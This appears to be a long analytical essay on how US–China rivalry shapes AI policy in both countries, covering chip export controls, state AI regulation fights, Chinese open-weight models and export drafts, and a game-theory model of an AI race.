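The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that the government's support for AI companies and its limits on chip exports paralleled the industry's lobbying. We would expect to see this if the lobbying worked, but also if companies and officials were reacting separately to the same Chinese progress.

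Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu it was an "open secret" in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. In two disputes over regulation, however, the side that invoked China won the first but lost the second.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, would have required developers of large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. Transformer describes it as the first proposed American law to require companies to test the safety of powerful models before releasing them.

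Andreessen Horowitz invoked China most bluntly against California's AI regulation bill. On a campaign website with a form letter for voters, the firm claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued more generally that the bill would weaken America's position as the world's technology leader.

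OpenAI (2024) named China only once in its letter to Wiener. It argued mainly that the federal government should regulate advanced AI, because federal agencies have the expertise to deal with threats such as biological weapons. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

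Supporters of the bill also appealed to fear of foreign rivals. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, warned that "our adversaries" might steal a powerful model from a leading laboratory. In The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*, he praised the bill because it would make companies protect their systems. If Weber was right, the bill would have helped the United States keep its lead.

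Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his veto message doesn't mention China. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it would impose strict rules on even basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. He rejected the idea, close to OpenAI's main argument, that California had no role in regulating AI's effects on national security.

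The China argument probably did not decide this dispute. Newsom may have had reasons he didn't write down, and he did worry that the bill would curtail innovation. But he also boasted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, several of which opposed the bill. Wanting to protect a local industry explains his veto at least as well as fear of China does.

### Attempts to block state AI laws

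In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led an effort to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in Trump's tax bill. The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it from the White House.

Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, both wanted to beat China but disagreed about whether states should regulate AI. At a Senate hearing in May, Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Cantwell said that "we want to win against China", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records. Less than two months later, she co-sponsored the amendment that removed his moratorium on state AI regulation.

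According to Inside Privacy, opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that it would block state laws that protect children and consumers' privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost. He then named China among those who "hated the moratorium", along with Newsom and a teachers' union leader. PBS noted that he left out the many Republican state officials who had opposed it. StateScoop reported that Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, also complained after the vote that state rules would hold America back in its race with China.

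The moratorium failed even though the White House and rich companies backed it and its supporters used the China argument, which is strong evidence against Samm Sacks's generalisation. The argument may have won some votes before the deal collapsed, but it didn't outweigh senators' concern for children and for their own states' laws.

OpenAI made a milder version of this argument in California that August. Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom that Chinese companies would "benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards" (Lehane 2025). He asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the US government. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, so it evidently didn't think all regulation would help China.

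Trump then bypassed Congress with an executive order on 11 December, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he declared that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order doesn't name China, but Trump said in a statement about it that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us", according to Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States' Regulatory Efforts*.

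He gave other reasons too, complaining that companies would have to follow 50 sets of rules and that some states wanted to put "ideological bias" into AI models. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union used the race with China to argue against the order, saying America would not win if the AI used by schools, employers and hospitals was unreliable.

Trump's order hasn't stopped states from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that state regulation was increasing despite his warning. That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed blocking state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

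Companies have also made this argument to voters. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". This spending shows that the companies care about the outcome, but not that voters care about China, since a candidate can use the money to win on other issues.

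### Chip exports

Fear of China clearly helped bring about the chip controls of October 2022. The controls reduced American chipmakers' sales, so the industry's interests can't easily explain them. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that all their background conversations with Biden's most senior officials came back to the subject of China. Officials' private comments about their own motives are some of the best available evidence of influence.

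As the policy developed, the fear narrowed to China. Paul Triolo says in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that people in this debate first worried, in 2021 and 2022, about anyone misusing advanced AI, and then focused on China as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first.

People worried about AI safety were closely involved. Jason Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford before he worked for the national security commission that Schmidt chaired. According to WIRED, he was one of several people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office and did key work on the controls. Open Philanthropy, which focuses on global catastrophic risks, funded CSET and RAND. Safety advocates therefore helped make rivalry with China central to AI policy, and opponents of safety rules later used that rivalry to argue against them.

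Anthropic and Nvidia both say America must stay ahead of China, but they disagree about whether to sell it chips. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that "it is mortgaging our future as a country to sell these chips to China", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips, arguing that refusing to sell them would encourage China to make its own.

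Much of the disagreement over chip export controls is about when AGI will arrive. The controls make the most sense if AGI arrives before China can build its own chip industry. If it comes much later or never, American companies will have given up a huge market for little benefit. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". People who agree with him have much less reason to want strict controls.

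Each company's position also suits its business. Nvidia sells chips, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that licensing rules for its H20 chip led to a charge of several billion dollars for unsold stock. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that need chips, so its stance on chips would make commercial sense even if its fear of China were not sincere. The fear probably is sincere, because Anthropic has also cut off Chinese-owned customers, which presumably cost it some revenue.

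Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, took a position between them. She agreed that the government should control the most advanced chips, but she saw selling less advanced ones as an opportunity to spread American technology. In 2025 the Trump administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. The payment is hard to explain as a security measure, because it doesn't make the chips any less useful to the Chinese military.

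Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the loosening of chip controls to American companies seeking growth abroad, and says the earlier controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. Fear of China explains why Washington has chip controls, but not why it loosened and then tightened them, since both sides of the debate invoked that fear throughout.

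### Military spending on AI

The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Defence officials and contractors had cited China when they asked for more money. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, warned of Chinese ambitions while calling on technology companies to work with the military. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending.

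Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. He may have meant military or government spending, since American technology companies now spend far more on AI than their Chinese rivals. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, said that "either we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI", according to Transformer's account of the industry's lobbying.

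Scale AI won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. These contracts give both men a strong motive to stress the threat from China. But they don't show that stressing the threat won the contracts, because the Pentagon may simply have wanted the software.

The effect of the China argument is especially hard to isolate in military AI, because preparing for a possible war with China is part of the Pentagon's job, and a request for military AI would normally mention China. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also gave armies a reason to spend more on drones and the software that guides them. A researcher might measure the effect of fear by checking whether the Pentagon's AI programmes grew faster when officials justified them by citing China than when they cited other needs, such as maintenance or logistics.

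### Chinese open-weight models and distillation

In this dispute, the American laboratories and many of their potential customers have different interests. The laboratories sell access to closed models, but American businesses like the open-weight models that Chinese companies give away.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. According to The Record, they found that companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

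The danger depends partly on how a company uses the model. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to China, but it could still inherit weak safeguards, political censorship or hidden flaws, and it may come to depend on a Chinese developer for the next version. These risks are good reasons to keep such a model out of a power station, but weaker reasons to stop a delivery company from using one to sort customer complaints.

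The chairs seem to have recognised the difference, since they asked for limits on sensitive uses rather than a general ban. Fear of China was certainly central to their report, because cheap French models would hardly have attracted the same attention. But their recommendations are not law, so the report is evidence of what the chairs think, and not yet of how much their fear can affect policy.

Distillation makes the dispute more bitter. After Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) claimed that Chinese developers had closed the gap "often using highly suspicious means", on the Communist Party's orders. American agencies were more cautious in September, saying that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying.

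In June 2026 an American order limited foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. This could make distillation harder, although Chinese developers were already reaching Claude through relay services. The order also covers people from friendly countries, so fear of China may be only part of the reason for it.

The chip controls may have encouraged Chinese developers to build the models that now worry Congress. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* describes them responding to scarce computing power with more efficient models and better software. More efficient models also cost American businesses less to run. Some of these efficiency gains would have happened anyway, because companies everywhere want to spend less on computing.

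### Calls to slow AI down

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Within about a week, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was considering official talks with China about AI, led by Bessent.

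Doug Kelly, head of the American Edge Project, said that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers like Senator Sanders were "walking right into it". The Washington Examiner also suggested that Beijing was working through him. Kelly's fear had some basis, since OpenAI has reported groups of accounts, probably from China, that tried to influence American debates about AI. But a foreign government can promote an opinion that many Americans already hold for their own reasons, and neither Kelly nor the Examiner is known to have shown that Chinese propaganda influenced Sanders.

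Accusations of helping China can stop a debate before anyone discusses the evidence. A senator who thinks AI companies should slow down first has to explain why he isn't helping China. The accusation is also almost impossible to disprove, because the Chinese government might well like some of the policies that would make Americans safer.

The administration has accepted some safety measures. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). He was evidently willing to accept some delay despite fear of China.

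The argument peaked in September. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed a coordinated slowdown. This was a big change for Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Trump refused. He played down the need for checks on AI and said he didn't want to give up America's edge over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

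"We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," Trump said (quoted in Rendall et al.). Some of his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position. Some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards, but CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that Congress was doing little.

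Trump's answer is better evidence that fear of China influences policy than a lobbyist's letter is, because he made the decision and cited China as a reason. But he had opposed most AI regulation since his first day in office, so he might have refused even without Chinese competition.

In January 2025 David Sacks argued that the United States had to deregulate because China was close behind. In September 2026 Trump argued that the country was ahead and so shouldn't slow down. If both a narrow race and a clear lead are reasons not to slow down, news about Chinese AI can't change the conclusion. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants a lead so that American laboratories can pause.

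Rendall and colleagues argue that even people who worry about China should oppose a race to superintelligence. They warn that America might lose, that each country's uncertainty about the other's AI could help start a war, and that whichever country wins could lose control of what it has built. They want the United States to improve safety on its own and with others. They think China doesn't yet seem determined to race, but their advice would be much riskier if Beijing had a secret programme to build superintelligence.

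### The case for taking the fear seriously

Many people who invoke China have no financial stake in the argument, and some who do are probably sincere. A company can also benefit from an argument that is correct. Liu says that some advocates of the race narrative have legitimate concerns. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises American strategy but agrees that the competition and the risks are real.

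The rivalry also extends beyond AGI. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, argues that AI is becoming part of the industrial base on which economic and military power depend. If so, falling behind would weaken the United States even if nobody built a superintelligent machine. Drexel (2026) adds a moral concern in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*. He thinks AI will increasingly shape human experience, so its builders' values matter. But he says American leaders can't agree on how to make AI advance American values, which suggests that winning the race wouldn't settle which values AI advances.

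The hardest argument to answer is that if American laboratories slow down and Chinese ones don't, the lead may pass to developers who take fewer precautions. Anthropic's figures on how few Chinese laboratories publish safety tests make this a reasonable worry.

Whether slowing down reduces the risk of catastrophe depends partly on how likely China is to build the first superintelligent system and how dangerous that system would be. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a rushed American laboratory is first, 5 per cent if a careful American one is and 15 per cent if a Chinese one is. If China has a 10 per cent chance of being first in an all-out race, the overall risk is 10.5 per cent. Slowing down to be careful then reduces the risk as long as China's chance of being first stays below 55 per cent. If a Chinese laboratory's risk were 30 per cent instead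 of 15, slowing down would help only if China's chance stayed below 28 per cent. Anyone who also fears Chinese domination would set the limit lower.

To defend racing, someone needs to show that Chinese laboratories are much more dangerous than American ones, or that a modest American delay would very probably put China ahead. With an American lead of at least several months, a pause of a few weeks is unlikely to put China ahead, but a two-year pause easily could. A coordinated slowdown would avoid this risk if both countries kept to it, and each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

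The argument that restricting AI would let China take the lead is much weaker against ordinary regulation than against a long pause. SB 1047 would have required precautions, and most state laws deal with matters such as deepfakes and children's safety. Complying with such laws costs money and may delay some products, but an opponent who makes this argument against a law should be able to estimate how many weeks of delay it would cause.

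## How fear of the United States shapes Chinese AI policy

The influence of fear on AI policy is harder to trace in China than in the United States, because Chinese ministries make most AI policy in private and Chinese companies rarely criticise it in public. American companies argue about China in newspaper advertisements and Senate hearings, where outsiders can see what each one is asking for. Fear of the United States probably affects China's effort to replace American chips, its rules for chatbots, and its new limits on the technology that Chinese companies may send abroad.

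### Self-reliance after the chip controls

Officials in Beijing wanted to depend less on foreign technology long before Washington restricted chip sales in October 2022. China's 2017 plan already listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses. The controls then cut off a supply that China had previously only risked losing. A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) calls these events the "dual shocks" of 2022 for Chinese developers, who learned within weeks that they were behind and couldn't buy the best equipment for catching up.

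In late 2025 the Chinese government told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Jinghan Zeng, a professor at City University of Hong Kong, told World Geostrategic Insights that the main motive was a belief that relying on foreign technology is risky. He added that Chinese companies had lobbied for the rule because a protected market helps them. They would have wanted one anyway, but after 2022 they could point out that the United States had already cut off supplies once.

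Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese companies can use. The estimates give some idea of how much Chinese-made chips matter under different American policies.

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
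| Looser: Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter: strict enforcement against smuggling and renting | 17 times | 5 times |

Chinese success at chipmaking would cut the American advantage by a factor of about 1.7 under the looser policy and 3.4 under the tighter one. If these estimates are roughly right, tighter controls double China's relative benefit from building a good chip industry. A Chinese official who expects tighter controls would then have a strong reason to fund a domestic chip industry, even if its first chips are poor.

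The policy also has drawbacks, which Rhodium thinks Beijing underestimates. A laboratory that needs chips in 2027 can't use those from a factory that opens in 2030. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, says American pressure might make Chinese AI stronger but won't do so automatically. She expects higher costs at first and then a push to find substitutes. If Chinese companies duplicate each other's work or settle for inferior replacements, she thinks the pressure could make the gap with the United States harder to close.

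Scarce computing power has also affected what Chinese engineers build. Graylin and colleagues describe Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 of the company's AI chips to work as a single large computer. A company that can't buy the best chips can partly make up for this by connecting many weaker ones.

The link between chip controls and open-weight models is less direct. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that a company with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the congressional commission USCC, adds that outside developers adopt and improve the models, which attracts more users. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen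 models on Hugging Face. Luong thinks this helps Chinese laboratories stay close to the best American ones despite their shortage of computing power.

But Chinese companies had other reasons to publish their models. Webster mentions attracting investors' attention, recruiting staff and, in Alibaba's case, the hope of selling cloud services to foreign users of Qwen. He also traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to the 2017 plan, so the government favoured openness in general five years before the controls. The controls probably made open release more attractive, but some companies would have chosen it anyway.

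MERICS, a German research institute, says that Beijing worries about losing foreign capital and access to global software communities, as well as chips. Releasing models openly may offer some protection, because an American order to stop working with Chinese developers would be harder to enforce if thousands of American programmers were already building on Chinese models.

### Two fears behind the chatbot rules

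According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), ChatGPT made the Chinese government worry that China was losing ground in technology and in its strategic competition with the United States. The government also worried that a chatbot could threaten the Communist Party's ideology and hold on power. Zeng argues that it responded by regulating generative AI to keep the country stable while trying to improve China's own systems.

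These two fears give officials reasons to favor opposite rules. Suppose a Chinese company could release a chatbot in March or spend three more months checking how it answers questions about Xi Jinping and Taiwan. An official who feared only American technology would want it released in March, while one who feared only political trouble would want the checks done first.

Some Chinese scholars worried both about falling behind in AI and about losing control of information. *A Reshaped World?*, an article by researchers at Huaqiao University, argues that leadership in AI will affect how power is distributed among countries, for reasons that include productivity growth, the ability to set standards and control of information. On this view, a country that falls behind in chatbots may also lose some control over what its people read, so building good Chinese chatbots addresses both concerns.

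When Chinese regulators revised their draft rules on generative AI in 2023, they mostly relaxed requirements that would have slowed research and barely loosened those on political content. China's internet regulator published the draft in April, five months after ChatGPT appeared. It required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no company could honestly do for a model trained on billions of web pages. The final version, published in July, instead required effective measures to improve the data. It also explicitly exempted companies and research institutes that don't offer their systems to the public in China. Chatbots for the public still had to uphold "core socialist values".

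Fear of falling behind would explain this pattern well, and Singer and Sheehan's argument that China's AI policy shifts with its view of its own strength supports this. But in 2023 the Chinese economy was also recovering weakly from the pandemic, and officials were trying to reassure technology companies after a long regulatory crackdown. They might have softened the draft for those reasons alone, even if ChatGPT had come from a friendly country.

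There is good evidence that domestic economics drives much of China's AI policy. Transformer quotes an article in People's Daily in which the state planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The current Five-Year Plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would probably require. These policies look like an attempt to raise productivity and cope with an ageing population.

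The economic explanation therefore seems better for the general direction of policy, but it doesn't rule out fear as a reason for the changes in 2023. The two are also hard to separate, because an official who worries about growth will worry about American companies taking the most profitable new industry. Ministries' internal comments on the draft would help to separate them. If ministries objected that the draft would let OpenAI pull further ahead, rivalry mattered, whereas complaints about jobs and investment would favour the economic explanation.

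China's lack of a general AI law is even weaker evidence that fear of the United States shapes its policy. The State Council's lawmaking plans for 2023 and 2024 listed such a law, but its 2025 plan left it out. Officials may have feared burdening Chinese companies during a race with American ones. They may also have preferred narrower rules, which ministries can change quickly as the technology develops. No public document appears to connect the delay to the United States.

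Beijing's official position is that it can pursue both AI development and security. The 2023 rules commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", an idea Webster traces to a 2014 declaration by Xi. In a July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two, so he thinks people who quoted only the line about open source misread the speech.

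### The Action Plan and Chinese safety advocates

American statements can also affect debates in China about AI safety. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that at one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China advocating safety guardrails.

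A Chinese adviser who proposes that laboratories test their models for longer has to explain why China should slow down while the United States says it is racing to dominate. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI similarly complained to Transformer that describing AI development as a race crowds out more useful policy.

Still, this is one unnamed person's remark, relayed by an American critic of the race narrative. The participant had an incentive to blame Washington, since blaming the Party for weak safety rules would be riskier. The remark also doesn't show that any proposal failed. China published its own governance plan three days after the American one, and Xi's speech a year later ended with a call for better measures against loss of control. The Action Plan evidently didn't make safety an unacceptable subject in Beijing. It may have made binding limits on Chinese laboratories harder to win,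 but showing that would require finding a proposal that lost support after July 2025 and asking the people involved why.

### Limits on foreign access to Chinese models

In 2026 Chinese officials began to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones, according to three people familiar with the talks. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report that The Straits Times carried on 8 July, describes meetings that the commerce ministry held over the previous month with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies. Two of the three people said the limits could apply to open models as well as closed ones.

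According to one of the three, officials also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to steal or leak AI technology, and restricting who can invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported similar talks with chip companies, as Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) noted.

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a much more detailed proposal, which would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the state television account that had attacked Anthropic in August, the draft would ban companies from exporting large models trained on China's "core data", and AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. Companies would need permission to export other advanced models (summarised in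 Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

Under China's draft controls, a model would count as advanced if it took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft doesn't specify which rankings count. Chan Ho-Him's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) reports that two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, already exceed the parameter threshold.

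The draft is milder than the July reports suggested.

| Idea under discussion in July | Position after the October draft |
|---|---|
| Limit foreign access to the best models | Foreigners can still use them through apps, websites and programming interfaces; moving the technology itself abroad needs permission |
| Include open models | Models that are already public are exempt, and open-source exports get simpler licences |
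| Treat AI theft as a national security offence | Outside the draft, which deals with exports |
| Restrict investors in AI start-ups | No general limit, but exporters must register if a foreign entity gains control of a listed technology |

The registration requirement took effect at once. On 22 October, less than a week later, the state media account Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could continue to release open models and license their technology abroad. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, and a state media account has an interest in reassuring foreign customers. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version.

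The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is letting technology flow out while making clear that it can stop it. That seems right. The draft would not affect Kimi K3, which is already public, but an open successor of the same size would apparently need at least a simplified licence. An official could then delay its release without any new law.

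### What the export draft responds to

Fear of American AI was part of the background to these talks. Two of the people who spoke to Reuters said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. But limiting exports of Chinese models would not fix those flaws. At most, officials may have concluded from Mythos that a very capable model is a strategic asset, and that a country that has one shouldn't give it away.

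The commerce ministry gave different reasons for the revision. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry called it routine, said it was not aimed at any country, and warned that people could use AI to write malicious software and attack critical infrastructure. Webster had suggested in August that Beijing might eventually restrict open models because of cyber risk, though at that point American and British government testers had found that recent Chinese models still lagged in offensive hacking.

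Chinese commentary also shows resentment of American restrictions. Cui Fan, a trade expert at a Beijing university, said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that certain countries restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology. He said the export control list would keep others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work. He didn't name the United States, but most readers would have assumed he meant it.

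The same draft also covers 12 solar technologies and five in biomedicine, which neither hacking nor Mythos can explain. Chinese companies lead the world in solar power, and the ministries evidently also want to protect industries in which China is ahead. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura similarly told Reuters that Beijing prefers to keep research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. The AI rules could follow from the same commercial policy, and fear of the United States may have made them stricter or brought them forward.

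Commercial interest also limits how far Beijing is likely to go in restricting Chinese open models. An official said in July that these models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The number of users is smaller, since one company's computers may download the same model thousands of times. But the official's use of the figure suggests that the government values these downloads and would probably not stop them as soon as October.

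### Lobbying in private

Chinese companies do try to influence policy. Besides the chipmakers that asked for a protected market, companies reportedly warned regulators at meetings in July about the effects of tighter export controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. But the commerce ministry called the meetings and set the subject. The public learned of them from people who weren't authorised to talk, and none of the three named companies answered Reuters' questions. Nvidia, by contrast, publicly criticises the US government's chip controls.

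The companies' warnings may have worked, since the October draft left their foreign sales largely unrestricted. But the July talks were still at an early stage, and officials may never have intended to go further. Comparing the two versions can't show which explanation is right. Researchers studying American policy can at least compare a company's public letters with the final law.

Chinese companies also speak for themselves less in disputes with Washington. Anthropic made its own accusations about distillation, but it was China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) that answered American plans to investigate and punish Chinese AI companies. The ministry accused the United States of "stigmatizing Chinese companies" and of imposing sanctions on fabricated grounds. A company whose government speaks for it can't easily admit to copying a rival's model or say it would rather negotiate.

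Public dissent is even rarer. Every expert in the Global Times article on the export draft approved of it, including a solar executive who spoke anonymously. Some disagreement would be expected, since the measure could cost companies foreign business, and researchers at major Chinese laboratories were privately asking whether the rules covered models that they train or run on foreign-owned servers. Disagreement does exist, as in the split over American chips that Lizzi Lee describes, but outsiders usually hear of it second-hand, so an American reader could easily mistake the public unanimity for a national consensus.

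## How each side's fear feeds the other's, and what might reduce it

Fear in one country can raise fear in the other, a pattern called a security dilemma. American chip controls and China's effort to replace American chips are an example. A simple model from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, shows how this loop can start and when reassurance could stop it.

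### A race that neither country wants

Two countries, North and South, must each decide whether to race towards powerful AI or hold back long enough to test it properly. Each decides without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs for North, and South's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | South holds back | South races |
|---|---|---|
| North holds back | 4 | 0 |
| North races | 3 | 2 |

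Both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gains a lead but accidents become more common, so its payoff is 3. The country that holds back gets 0.

Let *q* be North's estimate of the chance that South will race. North can then expect:

- from holding back: 4(1 − *q*) + 0*q* = 4 − 4*q*
- from racing: 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 3 − *q*

Holding back is better when 4 − 4*q* is greater than 3 − *q*, which is when *q* is below one third. So a country that would much prefer mutual restraint will still race if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will.

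Now suppose North puts the chance at 0.6 and South puts it at 0.2. North expects 1.6 from holding back and 2.4 from racing, so it races. South expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. When South sees North racing, it races too, because it would get 2 from racing and 0 from holding back. Both countries end up with 2 when they could have had 4, although only North was afraid at the start.

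North may never discover its mistake, because nobody can observe what South would have done if North had held back. South is now racing, as North predicted, and an official in North could sincerely cite this as proof that the fear was justified.

### When reassurance stops working

The result changes if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. North then expects 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 5 − 3*q* from racing. This beats holding back by 1 + *q*, which is always positive, so North should race whatever it believes about South. Even if South could prove that it would hold back, North would still race, because racing would be worth 5 and holding back only 4.

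Belief in a decisive strategic advantage has this effect because it makes winning alone the best possible outcome. Reassurance can only lower *q*, and no value of *q* is low enough here. The forum essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* similarly blames the race on the promise of a system that would let the United States dominate the world's future.

Only one country has to believe in a decisive advantage for both to end up racing. If American officials think racing alone is worth 5 and Chinese officials think it is worth 3, the Americans will race and the Chinese will follow once they notice. This may be fairly close to reality if Kyle Chan is right that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI, although American officials disagree about how near AGI is.

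Smaller changes matter too. If racing alone is worth 3.5, holding back is the better choice only when *q* is below 0.2. South's *q* is already 0.2, so it would be on the verge of racing without any provocation.

Inspections could help even if neither country came to trust the other. Suppose they let North detect the other country's crash programme early enough to partly catch up, so that holding back alone was worth 1.5 instead of 0. If the payoff for racing alone was still the original 3, holding back would be the better choice whenever *q* was below two thirds. North would therefore hold back even with its estimate of 0.6 for *q*.

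When racing alone is worth 5, the two countries need more than a better chance of catching up. They would have to be able to detect cheating and respond before anyone won, so that a cheat could expect 2 instead of 5. That is hard to arrange for software. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and proposes, as one alternative, an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

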